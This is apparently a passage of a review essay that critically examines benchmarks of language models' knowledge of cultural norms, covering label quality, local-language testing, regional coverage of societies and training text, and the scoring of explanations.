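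The harmful-reply rate was 2% to 17% when the statement presented a local norm as universal, 41% to 71% when it named the wrong country, and 44% to 87% when it presented a universal norm as local.

Some of these "harmful" replies may be correct. The statement that Norwegians consider torture wrong is true, and a model can reasonably accept it without implying that other nations disagree. GPT-5.5 was instructed to make the norm seem to originate in one culture or be unique to it, so some statements are probably false while others only hint at exclusivity. The judge's instructions say that every statement contains a deliberate error and don't provide a way to mark one as accurate. Two other judge models ranked the 21 models almost identically, and human reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.72). But they all used the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the statements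 were false.

### How sound the labels are

*ScopeBench* uses two meanings of "universal". The researchers define a universal norm as one that binds everyone regardless of culture, but the prompt for the labelling task defines it as one that applies broadly across most human societies. A right in a United Nations convention may bind every signatory, yet people in many countries may not observe it. A model that labels such a right "specific" could describe actual practice correctly and still be marked wrong.

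The annotators also had a strong hint, because they saw each norm with its proposed label and source and only had to agree or disagree. Better evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 100 norms from the text alone. They reached a kappa of 0.78, and their final verdicts matched 94% of the official labels.

Three annotators voted yes or no on each proposed label, so unless some abstained, at least two must have rejected the label for each of the 1,022 discarded candidates. Many of the discarded norms that the researchers inspected concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious diets, where a widely held value takes a local form. Removing these norms makes the two labels look more distinct than they are.

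Even the remaining norms may be easy to sort by their wording. For example, "No one shall be subjected to torture" sounds like a treaty, while a rule about chopsticks sounds like a custom. *ScopeBench* also assigns each norm a category. Using only the category, a program that labeled customs, religion and etiquette "specific" and social norms and laws "universal" would get 3,069 of the 3,323 labels right (92%), beating 10 of the 21 models. The models weren't given the category, but they could often infer it from the text. Rewriting all the norms in the same style would show how much the wording helps.

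The evidence that some of the universal norms are widely shared is also weak. The set includes 156 items from Social Chemistry 101, whose writers were mostly American. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (2023) uses rules from the same collection to represent American norms in a comparison with Chinese ones. Another 156 items have better support. They come from a dataset of everyday moral judgments introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), for which workers in India relabelled the test questions. Their majority verdict matched the American label 93.9% of the time.

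The specific norms have the opposite problem, because the tests assign each one to a single country. *ScopeBench* describes the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, since the gesture recalls a funeral ritual. But people in Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Taiwan follow the same rule. The rule is correctly labeled culture-specific, but the answer key wrongly accepts only one country.

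The design of the tests makes this more serious. One of the three wrong countries always comes from the same region as the credited one, and in *ScopeBench* East Asia consists of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The chopsticks rule holds in all four, so the East Asian country marked wrong is always a correct answer. The benchmark counts a "yes" for that country as an inflation error. In the final task, it counts accepting a true statement about chopsticks in Japan as a "harmful" reply.

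A norm credited to one country can also hold in countries from other regions. For example, an Islamic dietary rule credited to Egypt also applies to Muslims in Indonesia and Pakistan, which *ScopeBench* places in different regions.

In the country-by-country task, all 21 models accepted the country from the same region more often than either of the two countries from elsewhere. The researchers interpret this as imprecise knowledge of neighbouring cultures, but shared customs would produce the same pattern. People from the neighbouring countries could vote on the same norms to show whether they share them.

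### Keeping shared norms in the test

A filter that removed every norm shared between societies would discard useful questions. Egypt and northern Ethiopia share the norm of leaving food on the plate, but it still matters to a visitor who grew up finishing every meal. Filtering also doesn't guarantee broad coverage, since 86.5% of the exam questions that *Global MMLU* (2024) tagged as culturally sensitive concerned Western culture. Reporting accuracy by degree of specificity, as Ohashi and Iyatomi did for the Japanese tests, keeps the shared norms without letting them dominate the score.

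Another solution is to write questions for which common sense gives the wrong answer. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Yoruba of West Africa. Local experts wrote the questions and the correct answers. The researchers then removed the cultural details from each question, asked a model such as ChatGPT for a general answer, and used that answer as a wrong option. A third option misrepresents the local norm. In one question, an elder enters a room where a young man is sitting. The general answer is that the person who enters usually greets first, but the Yoruba rule is that the younger person must greet first.

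In English, GPT-5 got 98.5% of the 65 questions right and never chose the general answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 85.9% right and chose the general answer 9.2% of the time. A model can't score well on such questions by assuming that people behave the same everywhere, although it might still recognise the local answer by its wording.

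## Whether models know more when asked in the local language

Most norm benchmarks are in English, even when they concern people who speak another language. If a model fails an English question about weddings in Nepal, it may not know the custom, or it may have learned the custom from Nepali text but fail to recall it in English. Asking in Nepali doesn't reliably distinguish these cases, because a model that knows the custom may still misread the Nepali question.

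Raw scores are higher in English on some benchmarks and in the local language on others. When Gali and colleagues asked their questions about Yoruba norms in Yoruba instead of English, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 9 points to 89.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 34 points to 52.3%. Llama chose the option that misrepresents the Yoruba norm 38.5% of the time in Yoruba, compared with 4.7% in English. But in *CulturALL* (2026), translating questions from the local languages into English lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 36.4%.

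*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found almost no difference on average between asking in the local language and asking in English across seven countries. Models scored higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1 to 6 points. Results in the SemEval competition were also mixed. GPT-4.1 scored higher in French for France but higher in English for Morocco.

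*The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that nearly all of 26 models did worse in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. It doesn't attribute the drop to a lack of cultural understanding, because most of the models are also weaker in those languages generally.

### Subtracting command of the language

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate a model's command of a language from the access that language gives it to local knowledge. They tested 79 models in 13 languages on two kinds of multiple-choice questions, each asked in English and in the local language. The general questions, 2,058 per language, came from Global MMLU and need no local knowledge. The culture-specific questions, from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 for Chinese, Hindi and Korean, came from regional exams and similar sources. If a model does worse in Nepali than in English on the general questions,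 the drop should reflect its command of Nepali. A smaller drop on the questions about Nepal would suggest that Nepali gives it better access to local knowledge.

Comparing the drops in percentage points would be misleading, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. The researchers therefore used an item response model, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, both on the same scale:

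chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a point easier. Each model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. A program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until they fit the recorded right and wrong answers as closely as possible. The researchers then calculate:

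general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

local gap = the same difference, on culture-specific questions

knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

For Telugu and Nepali, the general gap averaged −1.22 and the local gap −0.27, so the knowledge gap was −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about Nepal in English. If switching to Nepali hurt its performance as much as it does on general questions, that chance would fall to 31%. With the measured local gap, it falls only to 53%. The model still does better in English, but by much less than its weak Nepali would suggest.

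| Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The rows are ordered from the languages with the least digital text and data to those with the most. Small mismatches in the subtraction come from rounding. The general gap averaged −0.79 and was not positive for any combination of model and language, so every model did better on general questions in English. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of the combinations.

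The local gap is more useful for deciding which language to ask in. It was mostly positive for the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they usually answered culture-specific questions better in the local language even without the adjustment. Models also tended to have a larger knowledge gap in the language of their developer's country. In Chinese, the knowledge gap averaged 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the others.

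### What the subtraction assumes

The method assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language. Zhang and colleagues hired native speakers to check the English translations of the culture-specific questions and kept only the top-rated translations. This removes obvious mistakes, but a faithful translation can still be harder to answer than the original, for example if it replaces a familiar local term with a clumsy English phrase.

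Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used about 100 small and medium-sized models to estimate the difficulty of each question separately in each language, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between two languages was 0.50 for a set of mathematics problems and 0.52 for questions from Global MMLU. On the mathematics problems, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. On Global MMLU, scientific and medical questions kept their ranking better than questions on other subjects.

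If translation makes some questions harder and others easier, the changes should largely cancel out over 2,058 general questions, though less so over 73 questions about Japan. If translation makes nearly all the questions harder, the item response model can't distinguish the added difficulty from lower ability.

Such a change would inflate the knowledge gap, because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while the culture-specific ones were written in the local languages and translated into English. Suppose translation in either direction lowers a model's measured ability by 0.2 points. The local language would then look 0.2 points worse than it is on the general questions and 0.2 points better on the culture-specific ones, so a model with no local-language advantage would show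 a knowledge gap of 0.4. The average knowledge gap across the 13 languages is about 0.75, so a drop of just under 0.4 points in each direction could account for all of it.

Memorisation would have the same effect, since models are most likely to have seen an exam question in its original language. It could also help explain why Chinese models do so well on Chinese exams. A set of culture-specific questions written in English and translated into the local languages would show how much these problems matter.

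Exam questions also cover more than everyday norms. The native speakers' instructions defined cultural knowledge to include local history, laws, geography and literature as well as traditions and social norms. A model may answer questions about a Greek law better in Greek because the law and most commentary on it are in Greek. It may have no such advantage on how late a guest may arrive for dinner in Athens, because English-language travel guides may explain this more fully than Greek texts do.

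### When only the language implies the culture

Users often write in their own language without mentioning where they live. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", but when the question mentioned Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

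The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They asked two-option questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They compared English questions that named the country with local-language questions that didn't. The models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the English prompt named the country. The difference reached 68 points for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B.

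These figures overstate the problem for norms. Many of the questions asked which of two names or cities was more likely to be the user's, and "I live in Turkey" makes Istanbul the obvious choice over Chicago. Gemma 2 9B rose from 43% to 100% on cities, but only from 75% to 86% on questions from CulturalBench, which are more like questions about norms. The main comparison also changes both the language and whether the country is mentioned, so part of Aya's difference may come from its weaker grasp of Bengali.

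Still, the models had knowledge that they didn't use. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, greatly reduced the difference. The researchers also measured how naming a country changed Gemma's internal state, then added that change while the model answered questions that named no country. This made local answers more common, and a change measured with English prompts also worked in the other languages. So at least some of the knowledge seems to be available whatever the prompt's language.

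However, naming the country made the models' stories and recipes more alike, and GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated them as more stereotypical.

Newer models still have trouble inferring the place from the language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as what the emergency phone number is. The American answer appeared in 50% of replies to questions in other languages, though it was correct for only 26% of the local cases. The models usually gave it alongside a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of replies they gave it instead of the local one. Where several countries share a language, as with Spanish, the models favoured those with more speakers. However, these questions test knowledge of facts rather than norms.

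A model may also work out where a user lives but not use that information in its answers. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with clues such as a French phone number. With two clues, the models almost always identified the country when asked, but they often answered other questions in the wrong units of measurement. Telling them to identify the country before answering largely solved the problem.

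### The norm survey in local languages

The survey of everyday norms allows a cleaner comparison because the prompt can name the society in both languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the languages of the original questionnaires, using 30 scenarios and 16 societies. The table gives the cross-cultural correlation (which societies are stricter) and compression (how large the differences are).

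| Model | Correlation: English | Correlation: local | Compression: English | Compression: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

All four models improved on both measures, but the correlations remained low. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide, and for most of the models the margin of error included zero change.

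The larger differences between societies may partly come from the languages themselves. If a model gives more extreme ratings in German than in Chinese, asking about Germany in German and China in Chinese creates a difference that has nothing to do with norms. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When Claude answered about each country in that country's language, its estimates spread out, and its compression rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But the share of the measured differences that its estimates reproduced hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. This share rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and fell for GPT-5, but each change was smaller than its standard error or barely larger.

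Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide another check, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so switching to Arabic can't create a difference between them. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed differences between the two countries each model reproduced, where 0 means none and 1 means all. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so no model recovered the differences in either language. This is only one pair of countries, and chance variation in the survey would lower the figures somewhat. Still, there is no sign that asking in Arabic brought out knowledge that asking in English did not.

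### What an English-only benchmark can establish

A high score in English shows that a model can correctly answer English speakers, such as visitors planning a trip, but local people may not get the same answers in their own language. Llama's score, for example, dropped by 34 points in Yoruba. If the questions name the society, the score is also weak evidence of how well the model answers users who leave it to infer the society.

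A model that scores low in English may still have the knowledge. When Uzor and colleagues asked for explanations of Igbo customs, six of the eight models scored about equally low on cultural accuracy in English and Igbo, so testing them only in English would have missed little. But an English-only test would have underestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.24 out of 2 in English and 0.58 and 0.78 on the two types of prompt that used Igbo.

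The language of the questions also affects comparisons between societies, because an English-only benchmark asks about Australia in its main language and about Japan in a foreign one. If a model answers questions about Japan better in Japanese, part of any lead Australia has over Japan would come from the choice of language. Benchmark designers could ask every question in both English and Japanese and count a norm as known if the model answers correctly in either. They would have to allow for the extra attempt, since a second independent guess among four options raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 25% to 44%.

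## Which societies are covered, and whether models know Western customs better

People who call language models Western-centred may mean that benchmarks leave out other societies, that training text describes them less, or that models answer questions about them less accurately. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. If a benchmark has no questions about Haiti, its scores don't measure how accurately models answer questions about Haitian customs. A model trained on millions of pages from Haitian websites may still give wrong answers about how Haitians greet their elders.

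### Many societies but few questions

Benchmarks that cover more societies tend to have fewer items for each.

| Benchmark | Societies | Average items per society |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas (test set) | 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups | 4 |
| Survey of everyday norms | 90 societies | 150 |
| NormAd | 75 countries | 35 |
| CulturalBench | 45 regions | 38 |
| BLEnD (2024) | 16 countries and regions | 500 |

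The 2,557 groups belong to the whole CultureAtlas collection, so some may not appear in the test set. Even with four items per group, flipping a coin would get at least three right 31% of the time, so a group's score would mean little. Measuring a model's accuracy for one group to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 items, or roughly a quarter of a million for all the groups.

The spread is also very uneven. In an appendix, Fung and colleagues count the sentences that concern a particular part of each country. The United States has 42,400, more than India (18,400), Italy (8,500), the United Kingdom (7,200) and Indonesia (6,400) combined. Relative to population, it has about ten times as many as India. Wealth doesn't explain all the differences, since Iceland has none, and Tunisia has 1,800 while Iran, with about seven times as many people, has 100. Albania, Guatemala, Haiti,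 Jamaica and Syria also have none. The table may miss some entries, because it lists zero for Kuwait although one of the published false assertions is about Kuwait City.

The counts for ethnolinguistic groups are even less closely related to population. Medumba, a language of western Cameroon, has the most entries in the table (145), while Kurdish, with tens of millions of speakers, has at most 12. Some varieties of Kurdish may have separate entries, because the international language codes divide it into several.

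### Who is available to check the items

Recruitment platforms limit which societies' norms researchers can have checked by local people. NormAd's items cover 75 countries, but Rao and colleagues used crowd workers from only three to check them. Chiu and colleagues came closer to local checking for CulturalBench. They selected Prolific annotators based on nationality and where they had mainly lived before age 18. These criteria would still admit people who emigrated as adults decades ago.

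The cap on questions per writer ranged from three to seven, depending on how many people were available in the region, so a region's 38 questions could come from as few as six people. When a question concerned a smaller group, such as African Americans or residents of Wales, Chiu and colleagues tried to find annotators from that group. Doing the same for ethnic groups in Zimbabwe would require a platform with enough members of each group.

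### What the training text contains

To compare benchmarks with training text, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labelled FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training language models that together contain 30.9 billion documents. A program tried to infer each page's region from clues in its web address, such as the ending ".de" or a folder named "/uk/", and found a region for 25.6% of the pages.

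For each combination of language and region with enough text, such as Arabic in Egypt, the researchers took up to 10,000 pages and grouped them into topics. They assigned each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, including norms and morals, knowledge, and dialects. Two of the researchers sorted 277 cultural benchmarks into the same categories.

All 266 combinations of category and world region had at least 50 documents, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked a benchmark for 11 of the 14 categories, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6.

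However, fifty documents is a very low threshold for a collection of this size. Al Ghussin and colleagues also found gaps in the text when they looked at individual combinations of language and region, where 63.9% of the cells had text but no benchmark and 7.7% had neither. The collection has 1.33 billion documents in British English but only 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. Even with that much text, British English has no benchmark for eight of the 14 categories.

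Much of the text for some regions is in English. The Caribbean has 66.5 million English documents and 3.6 million in its other main languages. Middle Africa has 20.5 million in English and 1.6 million in its other main languages, although English is an official language in only one of its countries, Cameroon. People elsewhere, or local businesses writing for visitors, probably wrote many of the English pages. An earlier version of the analysis used only about a fiftieth of the English text and found too little text for the entire Caribbean. Training a model on a small sample of the English web could recreate that gap.

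The category labels are too unreliable to show how much text describes norms, such as table manners in Haiti. When two people sorted 100 topics independently, their agreement was low (kappa 0.25), and the automatic labels matched the answer they eventually agreed on in 22% of cases. The researchers repeatedly reassigned topics at random to reflect this error rate, and all 266 combinations still had enough documents, so some text exists for each region. However, about a third of the language and region combinations get more than half of their pages from a single website.

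### Collecting customs that are missing from the web

*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fill such gaps. The team collected foods, clothes, festivals, landmarks and similar items from 29 countries in 20 languages. Most are things, such as the kimono, rather than norms, but the same method could work for customs.

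The researchers first extracted items from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. They then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30 more per country and topic, and repeated the request ten times, telling it to exclude items already listed. Finally, people in nine countries contributed items on food, clothing and festivals, which added about 200 per topic that the other methods had missed.

Three local annotators checked the 30% of Gemini's items that were least popular in web searches, and an item stayed if at least one of them recognised it. This rule protects minority customs. If 30% of people in a country know a dish, it has a 66% chance of staying, compared with 3% under CulturalBench's rule that four out of five must agree. But it also lets in more mistakes. If each annotator wrongly accepts a false item 10% of the time, 27% of false items stay. The other 70% of Gemini's items had no human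 check, so a popular misconception could easily remain.

Stepanyan and colleagues used the collection to test which countries models mention when a question doesn't name one, such as which dishes to recommend to a chef friend. Averaged over seven topics, American items appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 53% of GPT-4o's, while Nigerian items appeared in 3% and 5%. Sport accounts for much of the American lead. In answers about festivals, Gemini mentioned the United States, India and Brazil equally often (80%) and China slightly more (84%). These figures measure what models mention by default, so a model that rarely mentions Nigeria may still answer questions about it correctly.

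### Whether the benchmarks agree

The table sets out the regional results of the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas (ChatGPT) | High-resource societies: F1 of 93.6 | Low-resource societies: F1 of 92.1 |
| NormAd | English-speaking countries (2024) | "African-Islamic" countries (2024); no clear gap in 2026 |
| CulturalBench | North America, South Asia | North Africa, Middle East, South America, Eastern Europe |
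| BLEnD, local languages | United States: 79%; Spain: 69% | Northern Nigeria: 21%; Ethiopia: 12% |
| SemEval-2026, multiple choice (GPT-4.1) | Ecuador, Bulgaria: 99.2% | Morocco: 84.9%; Japan: 89.0%; Australia: 90.3% |
| Survey of everyday norms | More developed societies | Less developed societies |

The benchmarks agree most about Africa, where scores are usually low, and conflict about other regions. In CulturalBench, models are weak on South America and Eastern Europe, but in the SemEval competition they scored higher on Ecuador and Bulgaria than on Australia. The size of any Western advantage also depends on whether Eastern Europe counts as Western.

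Research on other kinds of knowledge is also mixed. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that most models simulated people's values more accurately for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. But *Do You Know About My Nation?*, a 2025 study of factual knowledge, found that models did better in Western languages but no better on questions about Western countries. Some knew more about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain. The advantage in Western languages may partly explain BLEnD's very large gaps.

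### Why regional scores differ

Scores could show a false gap between countries or hide a real one if the questions differ in difficulty. CulturalBench's question writers chose their own subjects, so 39% of the Italian questions are about food and 24% of the Israeli ones are about religion. The writers could also test each question on a model and revise it to make it harder. If the model had learned little about Zimbabwe, a fairly simple question would be enough to produce a wrong answer, while an American writer might have to find something more obscure. The American questions would then be harder, and the scores would understate the model's advantage on American customs.

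Label quality can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model judges 90% of true-or-false items correctly for each of two countries. If 98% of the gold labels are right for one country and 88% for the other, and the errors are independent, the model will score 88% and 80%, an eight-point gap that comes entirely from the labels. Countries with few available annotators are the most likely to have poor labels.

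Economic development is harder to separate from these causes, because richer countries tend to have more web pages, more annotators and better surveys. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. Income explained 11% to 27% of the variation in errors between countries, depending on the model. In the survey of everyday norms, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences in the societies' rating patterns accounted for most of the link between error and development.

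A fairer comparison would give each society's questions to a new group of local people and compare the model's score with theirs. If Ethiopians scored 70% on the Ethiopian questions and Americans 95% on the American ones, a model with the same two scores would have no Western advantage relative to local people.

### Whether a country can stand for a culture

Some critics object to how benchmarks define culture, a problem that covering more countries would not solve. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks from an anthropological perspective. They argue that most benchmarks treat culture as a list of facts or a set of shared opinions, while anthropologists study how people interpret, dispute and change their customs in daily life.

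The critics object that benchmarks treat countries as cultures, which hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. They also object that researchers treat a few annotators as representative of a whole society, although class, generation and religion shape each person's answers. Majority votes then remove the disagreement between annotators. Other objections are that questions present a custom without its history and setting, and that benchmarks draw on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose contributors are mostly urban, Western and male.

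AlKhamissi and colleagues' classification of individual benchmarks is less convincing. Their table marks CultureAtlas (listed as "CulturalAtlas") for treating countries as cultures, although CultureAtlas also records provinces, religions and ethnic groups. The table doesn't mark NormAd for this, even though NormAd identifies each setting only by country. They also include NormAd among the benchmarks that use majority votes as gold labels, but its labels come from an etiquette guide.

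One answer to the first objection is to use smaller units. Madhusudan and colleagues compared five Indian regions and found that they often differed on customs that a national benchmark would treat as uniform. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest keeping countries as one layer alongside local communities and migrant groups. But each extra layer needs its own questions and annotators. If the number of groups grows faster than the number of items, each group is left with few items, as in CultureAtlas, which has four per group.

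Researchers can also record disagreement instead of discarding it. If three of five people in Shanghai say that giving red envelopes starts with marriage and two say that it starts with a first job, the benchmark can publish the split and ask models to estimate it, though five answers give only a rough idea of the split. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend also recording annotators' reasons and tracking changes over time. They cite FLEAD, a method that models each annotator's views separately so that the majority's views don't hide the others.

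The complaint about fixed facts is strongest when researchers present a score as a measure of general cultural competence. A guest in Egypt still needs to know whether to take off her shoes, and a benchmark can test whether a model knows this. AlKhamissi and colleagues would prefer to observe models in realistic, open-ended interactions. That requires judging the replies, and the best automatic judge in *JuICE* missed almost half of the cultural errors.

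### Scoring the explanation as well as the answer

In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) try to test understanding by asking models to explain their answers. They gave ten models 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, including NormAd and CultureBank. The models answered each item once with a label alone and once with a label and a short explanation. GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 1, using a different criterion for each benchmark.

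One of the four benchmarks, SpecNorm, is new and covers groups within countries. Vo and Koyejo selected 3,766 CultureAtlas statements that mention an ethnic group, a religion or a region. A language model turned each statement into a character, a situation and a question about whether some behaviour is acceptable. Always answering "yes" would get 65% of the questions right.

| Benchmark | What the explanation had to do | Lowest and highest model scores |
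|---|---|---|
| NormAd | State the whole norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Give the smaller group's norm, not a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA (tasks for web agents) | Interpret a cultural symbol | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that testing models only on labels overestimates their cultural competence, but the label results are mixed. Models were usually more accurate when they didn't write an explanation, but their average F1, with every type of answer counted equally, rose from 0.67 to 0.74 when they did. Writing an explanation may have led them to consider the less common answers.

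The scores for NormAd are probably too low, because nearly a third of its stories are neutral. The norm behind them is unrelated to the story, so a model that sees only the story and the country can't state it. If the sample contained the usual share of neutral stories, a perfect model would score about 0.69 for stating the whole norm, and the best model's 0.55 would be 80% of the maximum.

Vo and Koyejo also conclude that the four criteria measure independent skills. But they used each criterion on only one benchmark, so the differences may come from the stories and labels rather than the criteria. Applying all four criteria to the same explanations would distinguish these possibilities.

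Three people rated 400 of the responses, and GPT-5's scores correlated well with theirs (0.72 to 0.81). But the raters and GPT-5 were both instructed to compare each explanation with a single reference norm, so both could mark down a model that correctly describes a different local practice. SpecNorm also has only 1,000 items from 145 countries, so each model answered about seven questions per country, too few to show which groups it knows least about.
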